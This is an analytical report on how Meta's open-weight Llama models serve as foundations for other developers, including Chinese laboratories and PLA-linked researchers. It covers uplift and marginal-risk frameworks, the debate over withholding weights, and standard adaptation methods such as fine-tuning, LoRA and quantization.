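# Llama weights as foundations for other developers' and militaries' models

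## What Meta released and what others can take from it

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, released the family in stages between February 2023 and April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly kept their leading models on their own machines in those years and sold access to them, but Meta let outsiders download Llama and change it. Chinese companies, American defence contractors and researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) did so.

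People tend to use "using Llama" or "copying Llama" to describe several quite different acts. A firm may take Meta's finished model, take only the design, train its own model on text generated by a Llama model, or just read Meta's papers closely. A rival gains far more from some of these than from others.

### What is in the file

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a passage of text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each prediction by a long sequence of multiplications and additions using billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, a computer runs real text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely.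 After enough repetitions, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned about grammar, facts and programming. The working model consists of these weights and a fairly short program that runs them.

Pre-training, the first round of training on general text, usually accounts for most of the cost. The largest model in Meta's first release had 65.2 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Training took roughly 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each processing about 380 tokens a second. A single chip would have needed well over a century. Running a finished model takes far less computing. The 13-billion-weight version, which beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks in the paper, ran on a single chip.

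Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet very good at following instructions or doing specialized work. Developers improve these abilities through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. For example, ten thousand sample answers of 500 tokens each total 5 million tokens, or 1/200,000 of the number used to pre-train the 13-billion-weight LLaMA.

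An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whatever its licence permits. The alternative is an API, which lets customers send text online to a model on the company's own machines and get an answer back. A company that runs an API can watch for misuse and close accounts. Zuckerberg and many others call Llama "open source", but many people argue that the Llama models do not meet the strict definition of that term (Fortune, 2025), so this report uses "open-weight".

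### Why Meta cannot call the file back

At the usual two bytes per weight, the 65-billion-weight LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A copy works offline, does not need Meta's permission to start, and does not expire. Meta can take down its download page or sue a user who breaks the licence, but neither step disables a copy already on a disk in Beijing. To sue, Meta must identify the user and find a court with power over them.

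Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts downloads of Llama at more than a billion. That figure overstates the number of users, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but even a tiny fraction of that many copies would be too many to recall.

Meta's newest large release shows how fast weights now spread. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four services that offered the weights on the first day, and describes running the whole model on two Apple desktop computers. Before release, Meta gave the model extra safety training to make it hold up better against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to the model card quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Meta needs that training because it cannot put its own filters around a model on somebody else's computer.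 But the effects of the training are also in the weights, which a downloader can change.

### The Llama releases, 2023 to 2025

Meta could not recall the weights of its first Llama model after they leaked. It announced LLaMA (later written Llama) on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. The code carried an ordinary open-source licence, while the weights were for research only, as the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) also notes. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, a form of file-sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the file kept circulating. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have obtained the weights without Meta's approval from early March 2023.

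Meta stopped vetting applicants one by one when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and the licence allowed most commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", meaning that it was comparable to the best closed models of the time.

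| Release | Date | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 6.7 and 13.0; 32.5 and 65.2 | 1.0 for the smaller pair; 1.4 for the larger | Approved researchers, then leaked |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 | Public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | about 15 | Public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | about 15 | Public, under Meta's licence |
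| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 (17 active) | about 40 | Public, under Meta's licence |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 (17 active) | about 22 | Public, under Meta's licence |

The "active" figures for Llama 4 reflect a change in design. Each model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for any given token. A user needs enough memory for all the weights, but only the active ones add to the computation for each token.

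The table also gives a rough idea of how much computation went into training the models Meta released. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. By that rule, the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took about 67 times as much computation as the largest LLaMA had some eighteen months earlier. It is less clear whether a Llama downloaded in mid-2024 was worth more to its users than the original LLaMA had been to the people who got it by torrent, because by then there were also more models to choose from.

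### Meta's release policy in late 2026

As of December 2026 Meta publishes the weights of some of its models and keeps its strongest ones closed. It decides case by case.

Meta used to sound more committed to open release. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Time reported objections from people in AI safety, who warned that open release had already helped produce deepfakes and could lead to worse harms. By July 2025, Fortune reported, Zuckerberg was writing about the risks of superintelligence and saying that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

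Meta announced its next big model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as proprietary and a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow in the same family. He repeated the promise in measured terms on 10 August, writing in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He also wrote that Meta's board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

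On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with far fewer conditions than Llama's (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Meta has since opened some of its bigger models but not others. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta still planned to open version 1.2 but had not decided whether to open 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it announced what *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) calls its "most capable" models and offered them through its API. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights (42 billion active), under a licence of its own.

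Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with the extra safety training. If so, Meta released the weights of a model it had already surpassed twice. Lambert also ranks it behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer looking for a base model in late 2026 could find stronger domestic ones. That was not obviously true for anyone who chose Llama in 2023.

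### Four things another developer can take

A developer can download a Llama model and fine-tune it on their own data, which alters Meta's trained weights and produces a new model, called a derivative. One example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering model that researchers with PLA links built from a 13-billion-weight Llama. Running Meta's weights unchanged is also a use of them, but it produces no new model.

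The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. The largest LLaMA has 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. Anyone can read that in the paper and write a program, or adapt Meta's code, to set up a network of the same shape. The new network's weights are random, so the developer still has to pay for all of the pre-training. Meta's own team borrowed from other models in this way. Touvron and colleagues credit SwiGLU, a small formula that LLaMA applies inside each layer, to PaLM, a Google model that outsiders could not download. LLaMA uses the formula but none of PaLM's weights. They credit two other parts of the design to GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, so a developer who copied "the Llama architecture" was copying something that Meta had put together largely from other people's published ideas.

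Distillation means training one model on the text that another model produces, known as its outputs. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer this way, using the larger, closed Muse Spark. Distillation does not require copying any weights, and the two models can have quite different designs. Keeping weights secret therefore does not prevent it, since a paying API customer can also collect outputs, but open weights make it easier to do in quantity and unobserved. A model that has only learned from Llama's outputs contains none of Llama's weights. The law may not follow this technical distinction, and Lambert reads the Muse Spark Open licence as covering outputs as well as derivatives.

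Meta's papers contain a good deal of know-how about training and running models. The LLaMA paper describes the mixture of training data (67 per cent of it from one filtered collection of web pages), the cleaning steps, the learning rates and the methods used to save memory. Its most useful lesson may be about training length. Earlier research had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-weight model was still improving after a trillion, and a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a big one of the same quality. A laboratory with its own chips could use that finding without downloading Meta's weights. Papers are less help with skills such as keeping 2,048 chips working together for three weeks, which people mostly learn by doing.

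A model is a derivative of Llama only if it reuses the weights. With the other three kinds of reuse, the developer must still pre-train a model or start from another model's weights. Real projects mix the four, which causes much of the confusion. A team might fine-tune Llama's weights on text from a rival's model, and the result would be both a derivative of Llama and a distillation of the rival. Descriptions can also be ambiguous. *MediaGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for Chinese media, has an architecture section that essentially describes LLaMA's design. That description would fit a model that started from Meta's weights and one that copied the architecture and was trained from scratch equally well.

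How much Llama mattered to each group that took something from it depends on what the group would have done otherwise. It might have used another model or done the work itself, with much the same result. Or Meta's release may have given it a base and know-how that helped it get further, or progress faster, than it would have alone.

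## Substitution, foundation effect and how to measure the difference a release makes

Substitution happens when a release replaces work that a rival would have done anyway, or a model it would have obtained anyway. The rival downloads Llama, but would have reached the same capability at about the same time without it. A release has a foundation effect when it lets a rival reach a capability sooner or more cheaply, and the rival then builds further on it. "Rival" here means any developer or state that Meta or the American government would rather not help.

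Some cases are neither substitution nor a foundation effect. A police force that only runs a Llama chatbot in its offices may save a good deal of money, but it hasn't built anything on the model.

Uplift is what a group gains from a release compared with its best alternative at that date:

*uplift = cost or time to reach a capability with the best alternative − cost or time to reach it with the release*

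If a team could build a translation tool in ten months from the best other model and in seven from Llama, Llama's uplift is three months. If building from Llama would take longer, the team can use the other model instead, so uplift does not fall below zero in the short run.

### One laboratory at two dates

The figure means little unless it is tied to a specific group, capability and date. For example, a small Chinese laboratory that wanted a chat model in early March 2023, just after the LLaMA weights leaked, would have had BLOOMZ as its best alternative. BLOOMZ is an instruction-following version of BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had released in 2022. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese chat model with downloadable weights, did not appear until the middle of March. By mid-2024 the same laboratory could also have downloaded ChatGLM, Baichuan, Qwen and Yi, all from Chinese developers.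 The models in the table are real, but the months are invented.

| Group and goal | Date | Best alternative | With Meta's release | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, everyday chat in Chinese | Early March 2023 | 2 months (BLOOMZ) | 3 months (LLaMA) | 0 |
| Small laboratory, Chinese chat plus programming | Early March 2023 | 9 months (BLOOMZ) | 5 months (LLaMA) | 4 months |
| Large company with its own model half trained, Chinese chat plus programming | Early March 2023 | 5 months (its own model) | 4 months (LLaMA) | 1 month |
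| Small laboratory, Chinese chat plus programming | Mid-2024 | 1 month (Qwen) | 2 months (Llama 3) | 0 |

In March 2023 a team at Beike, a Beijing property firm, faced the choice in the top row when it wanted a model that would follow instructions in Chinese. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team picked a 7-billion-weight BLOOMZ because LLaMA and two other open models had not been specifically prepared for Chinese. The choice was sensible, since BLOOM came first when *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) compared open base models on a Chinese test that October. The paper credits BLOOM's training data, in which Chinese was second only to English.

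The four-month uplift in the next row is more speculative, but the Beike results show why a laboratory might have wanted a different base. The team's model was good at translation and brainstorming after a few hundred thousand training examples, but it was still poor at mathematics and programming after two million, and the second million had hardly helped. Ji and colleagues suspected that the examples were bad or the base model was too small.

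The zero in the bottom row is based on the assumption that Llama did not affect the supply of other models in mid-2024. Suppose Chinese developers had learned enough from Llama during 2023 to bring their own releases forward. Without Llama, the small laboratory would then have found older and weaker models in mid-2024, and might have needed three months instead of one. Comparing Llama 3 with Qwen gives an uplift of zero, which leaves out the two months that Llama saved.

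### Marginal risk

Much of the policy debate uses a related idea, marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the people behind it, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions made. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

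Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because people with no special skill could use an open image model tuned to depict a particular person. They were assessing the models of February 2024 and expected the risks to change as models improved.

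Marginal risk counts harm to society from misuse, while uplift counts a group's gain, whether or not anyone would call its project misuse. A Chinese company that studies Llama and then trains a better model of its own has misused nothing, so the framework has little to say about it. Nor can the framework decide by itself whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks. (One of the 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta.)

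Five months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, built its July 2024 report on open weights around this approach. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and greater than what already-released weights allow. The last comparison is close to the uplift formula, with the models already in circulation as the alternative.

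NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concedes that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence for holding a model back may emerge only after its release. As one remedy, it proposes tracking how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in the leading closed ones. This record would help to estimate how much sooner a release gives others a capability. For example, if other open models would have matched Llama 3.1 within four months, a rival whose best alternative was to wait for them gained at most four months from Meta's release. The estimate is unreliable if those later models borrowed from Meta's.

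### The argument that withholding weights achieves nothing

Some defenders of open release hold that keeping weights private would not slow rivals down at all. Set out in full, that argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals can get comparable weights elsewhere.
2. Those weights cost them no more.
3. The alternatives do not themselves depend on the release.
4. The release teaches rivals nothing lasting.

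The best-known advocates state only parts of this argument. Premises 1 and 2 together imply zero uplift on a given day, which is enough to show substitution on that day. The foundation effect challenges premises 3 and 4. Other developers may have improved the rival's alternatives by learning from Llama, and practice with Llama may help the rival train its own next model. In either case, even a long list of other downloadable models cannot show that the release made no difference.

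### Whether rivals can get comparable weights elsewhere

In his July 2024 letter on open source, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", because China could steal them instead. He wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and that most technology companies are far from being able to make it harder.

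This is plausible for a major intelligence service, but much less so for the small laboratory in the illustration or for military academics, who cannot order a theft and may never get access to what their country's spies steal. A theft also gives one company's model to one organisation, which has reason to keep it secret, whereas a public release makes the model available to everyone at once. The argument may therefore hold for the Chinese state but not for most of the Chinese groups that used Llama.

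By 2026 the argument no longer depended on theft. Nolan reports in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) that Zuckerberg now presents open American models as an answer to strong Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that he opposes restricting access to foreign models. Chinese models are now ahead of Muse Spark Open in Lambert's ranking, so premise 1 is easy to defend today, but that does not make it true of 2023.

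Even where the premise is true, it can mislead. Suppose two companies release equally good models, and having either one saves a rival six months compared with having neither. Removing one model would not slow the rival, because it could use the other. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though the two releases together saved the rival six months.

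Some company policies already include a similar idea. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and a model counts as critical only if the threat would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, neither of the two models in the example would qualify, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

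They accept that comparing a model with some baseline is generally sensible, but object to using a competitor's model. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies accept a series of small increases in risk without anyone noticing the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, every release makes the next one look safer. NTIA uses a baseline of the second kind, but says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

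It is also hard to establish whether models are comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Models with equal abilities may also have unequal safeguards, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Safeguards matter a good deal for casual misuse, but a competent laboratory can strip them from any weights it downloads, so capability is the better thing to compare for rivals with such laboratories.

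Researchers with PLA links built ChatBIT on Llama. In response, Acen (2025), in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, calls for shared rules on military uses of open models and for early-warning systems to detect them, but does not consider which other models those researchers could have used. One candidate is BLOOM, which Acen praises for its usage restrictions and documentation. Anyone could download BLOOM too, and its restrictions were no easier to enforce against a foreign military than Meta's.

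### What the alternatives cost

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for the whole Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. Many university groups could not afford that, but a large state could easily have paid to train a similar model instead of using Llama 2, if it had the chips and the people.

Chips are the harder part for China, because American export controls restrict its access to the best ones. Open weights have already been pre-trained on someone else's chips. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the chapter on foreign rivals in its July 2024 report, argues that using such weights could let a country avoid some of the investment in chips it would otherwise need for a model of similar quality.

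A closed model can also substitute for Llama, but using one exposes the user to its developer. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-affiliated groups that were using its models in cyber operations. OpenAI argued that with downloaded weights, those groups could have worked on their own hardware without dealing with the developer. NTIA concluded from the same case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Both can be right. An API may be a perfectly good substitute for a group with little to hide, but an army's intelligence branch would have to send secret text to an American company that can read it and close the account. Premise 2 can therefore hold for the first group and fail badly for the second, even if both want the same capability at the same time.

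Where Llama is cheaper than the alternatives, its users can also spend the savings on other things. NTIA suggests that companies could put the money into product improvements, marketing and new products, and that governments could put it into other technologies or training specialists. A rival can therefore gain from a release even if its language model is no better than it would have been without Llama.

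### Whether the alternatives owe anything to Llama

BLOOM passes this test easily, since its makers released it months before Meta announced LLaMA. Baichuan is a harder case because *CLEVA* (2023), which describes a platform for testing Chinese language models, lists it as a Chinese model with the same architecture as LLaMA. NTIA cites a broader claim by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to train models that performed similarly. If so, some of the alternatives to Llama that a laboratory could download in mid-2024 were available partly because of Llama.

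A shared architecture is weak evidence that Chinese developers depended on Llama, because Meta's own design was largely borrowed and Chinese engineers could read the same papers. Without Llama, they might have arrived at nearly the same network a few weeks later. Or Meta's release may have spared them months of expensive trials by showing which combination worked at scale. To tell which is true, one would need to know what the developers were already building in early 2023, what they changed afterwards, and how long those changes would have taken without Meta's example.

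Even a team that chose not to use Llama's weights could draw on work built around them. Ji and colleagues had ChatGPT write their training examples, using a method and starter questions from Stanford's Alpaca, a chat model built on LLaMA. Alpaca's contribution here was small, because earlier researchers had already shown that a language model could generate such examples from a few good ones. By August 2023, according to *CLEVA*, Beike's own series of models included versions built on LLaMA as well as versions built on BLOOM. The firm evidently found a use for both, which suggests that neither was simply a replacement for the other.

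### Whether rivals learn anything lasting

William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the case for premise 4 in Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of November 2024. He asked whether anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar" and answered, "No, I don't see how you can." He said China's best scientists collaborate too much with America's best AI scientists to miss new developments.

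This argument is about people and knowledge, and it claims that China would learn by other routes what it learns from Llama. That is enough for premise 4 if the other routes are about as fast, but Hannas's remark does not settle how fast they are. Even if nobody can exclude a country for good, a year's delay could matter a great deal in a field that changes every few months. The report also cites a CSET count of 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. That many institutions could learn from published papers and foreign colleagues, but they could also make good use of free weights, so the count supports either side.

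Contrary to Hannas, NTIA argues that people in rival countries can learn about architecture and training techniques from open models, and that this strengthens their work over the long term. But much of that knowledge is in Meta's papers, which Meta could publish without releasing the weights. To show that releasing the weights matters, a critic has to identify something people learn by working with them. The most likely candidate is practical skill. The team behind Chinese-Alpaca, for example, extended LLaMA's vocabulary to handle Chinese better, and skills of that kind carry over to the next model. But developers could also practice on BLOOM's weights, which had been available since 2022.

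Supporters of open weights sometimes make the case against premise 4 themselves. An industry letter of August 2026, hosted by Microsoft (2026), praises a long tradition of learning from existing technologies and building on them, which describes the foundation effect as a benefit. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg defending distillation on the grounds that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If American start-ups learn from open models, Chinese laboratories presumably do too. Zuckerberg could reply that rivals can also distil closed models, so they would still have plenty to learn from if weights were withheld. This reply has some force, but in making it he would concede that rivals learn something from open models, and the dispute would then be about how much more they learn from weights than from outputs.

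NTIA (2024) called the extent to which American open models support AI development in rival countries "unknown". It recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them for now.

### Free weights and dependence

In the long run, a release could also hold a rival back. A country that can always download a good American model may never build the teams, data collections and computing centres it would need to train its own. NTIA lists this among the benefits of open release, since foreign states with access to American open models may not want to spend the time, money and energy on creating their own industry. In that case, the rival would still save resources in the first year, but by the fifth it would be further behind than if Meta had released nothing.

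In the same chapter of its report, NTIA uses nearly the same mechanism to argue for both a danger and a benefit. Open models spare foreign developers the expense of training their own. NTIA argues in the passage on "countries of concern" that this saving speeds developers up, and in the passage on global adoption that it leads them to rely on American technology. NTIA does not say which effect to expect in a given country, noting that the trade-off between using open models and doing domestic research depends on the country.

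Downloaded copies of Llama keep working, so any dependence would be on Meta's next model. Meta interrupted that supply in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. A developer that had relied entirely on Llama would then have needed another source of new models, but Chinese models were readily available, so dependence on Meta in particular mattered little by that date.

Whether a release weakens or strengthens a rival depends heavily on how the rival uses the time and money it saves. A ministry that cancels its own training programme because Llama is free will probably grow more dependent. A company that sells a product built on Llama while its engineers prepare their own pre-training run is using Llama as a foundation, even if it deletes Meta's weights a year later.

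## How developers adapt Llama weights and what that saves

Developers who download Llama skip pre-training, but the model rarely suits their needs without changes. The first LLaMA, for example, was only a base model and handled Chinese poorly. Adapting the weights can take anywhere from a day on one machine to long runs on dozens of chips, so a developer's savings depend partly on how much adaptation the model needs.

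### Fine-tuning on instructions

The simplest way to teach the model to answer requests is to continue training it on requests paired with good answers. Training still adjusts the weights to predict the next token, but counts only errors in the answer, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

Touvron and colleagues raised the largest LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent by briefly fine-tuning the model on instructions.

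The best-known early example is Vicuna-13B. LMSYS, a group of researchers at American and Emirati universities, made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing site. This makes Vicuna a distillation of ChatGPT as well as a derivative of Llama. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), training took one day on eight A100 chips and cost around $300.

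LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. It based this claim on a test of 80 questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, wrote the questions, compared two models' answers to each one, and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics.

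The ratio of two models' scores also doesn't measure their relative ability. In the same test, the unmodified LLaMA, which nobody had trained to answer questions, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694. Judged by that ratio, it already had 74 per cent of Vicuna's quality.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) overstates the claim about Vicuna, putting it at roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 judged the comparison but was not one of the models compared. The error matters because Chinese military researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna.

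### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because, for every weight it trains, the usual procedure also stores the latest correction and two running averages of earlier ones. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

The weights in each layer form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take one matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together. For an input x, the layer now computes

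*h = Wx + BAx*

and the adapted matrix is W + BA. The developer chooses r, called the rank, and usually keeps it small. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the model that Meta released.

A typical matrix in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA is 5,120 × 5,120, so it has 26,214,400 weights. With a rank of 8, B and A have 40,960 numbers each, so the developer trains 81,920 numbers, or one for every 320 in the original matrix. Training so few numbers restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning on the four models they tried.

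On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. It shortened training time by only about a quarter, because every token still has to pass through all the frozen weights. LoRA therefore mainly reduces the number of chips needed. In one GPT-3 set-up, the weights LoRA added took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. A developer can send such a file to anyone who already has the base weights.

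### Teaching LLaMA Chinese

LLaMA handled Chinese poorly, partly because of its training data. Touvron and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of their main web collection and used Wikipedia articles only in languages with Latin or Cyrillic alphabets. LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also included fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, so every other character had to be encoded as three or four tokens representing raw bytes. This made Chinese slow to process, and because other scripts use the same byte tokens, the model could not easily connect them with meanings.

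In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) describe how their Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project encoded Chinese in fewer tokens. They built a Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and merged it with Meta's. Because some entries overlapped, the combined vocabulary had 49,953. One sample sentence of 28 characters went from 35 tokens to 16. In general the number of tokens fell by about half, which let the model write Chinese twice as fast and take in twice as much of it at once.

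A new token has no learned meaning, so the team then trained the models further on Chinese text with ordinary next-token prediction, which is called continued pre-training. The team used 20 gigabytes of text for the basic models and 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" versions, on up to 48 Nvidia A40 chips. It used LoRA inside the layers but fully trained the two tables that connect the vocabulary to the rest of the network. In the 13-billion-weight model, those tables hold about 511 million weights (2 × 49,953 × 5,120), nearly all of the 4.1 per cent that the team trained.

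Finally, the team fine-tuned the models on 2 million to 4.3 million instruction examples and called the results Chinese Alpaca. The examples included translations, the Stanford Alpaca set in English and Chinese, and answers collected from ChatGPT.

Cui and colleagues tested each stage on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. Guessing gets 25 per cent. These are the scores without any worked examples:

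| Version | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 26.7 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| After 20 GB of Chinese text | 27.1 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| After 120 GB of Chinese text | 26.8 | 27.8 | not trained |
| 20 GB of text, then instructions | 30.7 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| 120 GB of text, then more instructions | 36.4 | 41.5 | not trained |

Training on Chinese text alone barely changed these scores, and six times as much text did no better. The form of the test was probably part of the problem. When the researchers put five worked examples before each question, the 13-billion-weight model trained on 20 gigabytes reached 33.7, compared with 29.6 for the original. Training on instructions helped much more. Cui and colleagues suggest that the instructions also let the Plus models use their extra Chinese text. That may be right, but the Plus models also got more instructions,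 many on science, and a higher LoRA rank, so it's impossible to tell from the table which change raised their scores.

The finished models performed respectably for their size. On the C-Eval leaderboard of 9 June 2023, the two best scored just under 42, while BLOOMZ and GLM-130B, both several times larger, scored about 44. But anyone who only wanted high scores on Chinese exam questions had alternatives by then. ChatGLM-6B, a small Chinese model not built on Llama's weights, scored 38.9, and InternLM, a closed Chinese model, scored 62.7, well above ChatGPT's 54.4.

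### Preference training and quantization

Instruction examples give a model one good answer to imitate. In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same request. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the new version from drifting too far. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on the models, describes several rounds of instruction fine-tuning and DPO. According to the paper, Meta chose this approach because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

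Outsiders can do the same with little computing power. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, including a Llama 3.1 model, to behave more like tutors. One full cycle of fine-tuning, data generation, preference training and evaluation took about 18 hours of chip time. Cui and colleagues planned to try preference training but had not yet done so.

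Quantization makes a finished model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. A 13-billion-weight model takes up 26 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, 13 at 8 bits, and 6.5 at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Cui and colleagues found that their models predicted Chinese text about as well at 8 bits as at 16, and nearly as well at 6, but much worse at 3 and 2. Quantization degraded the 33-billion-weight model less than the smaller ones. It does little to reduce the cost of training unless it is used during training, as it was for the project's 33-billion-weight model. Its main benefit is letting people run the model privately, on cheap machines with no network connection.

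### What adaptation cannot supply

Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that the base model already has. Cui and colleagues tested three of their chat models on 200 tasks. GPT-4 scored the answers, and people then checked them. The 33-billion-weight model was trained on only a sixth as much Chinese text as the two smaller Plus models, and it wrote worse letters. But it scored 84.5 out of 100 on numerical reasoning, against 61.5 and 51.0 for the smaller models, and 84.0 on programming, against 67.5 and 62.5. Asked whether a kilogram of cotton or a kilogram of iron is heavier, both smaller models answered that the cotton was lighter.

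The team guesses that the larger model inherited these skills from the original LLaMA, since reasoning and programming depend relatively little on language. If so, a developer could improve a model's Chinese prose by training it on more Chinese text, but would need a larger base model from Meta to improve its arithmetic. LMSYS also found Vicuna weak at reasoning and mathematics.

When the team later repeated most of its recipe on Llama 2, the better base improved its Chinese results too. Before instruction fine-tuning, the new 13-billion-weight model scored 38.0 on C-Eval, while no earlier version of that size had scored above 29.2. After instruction fine-tuning, the advantage shrank to about one point, so users of the finished chatbot gained less from the new base than the first comparison suggests.

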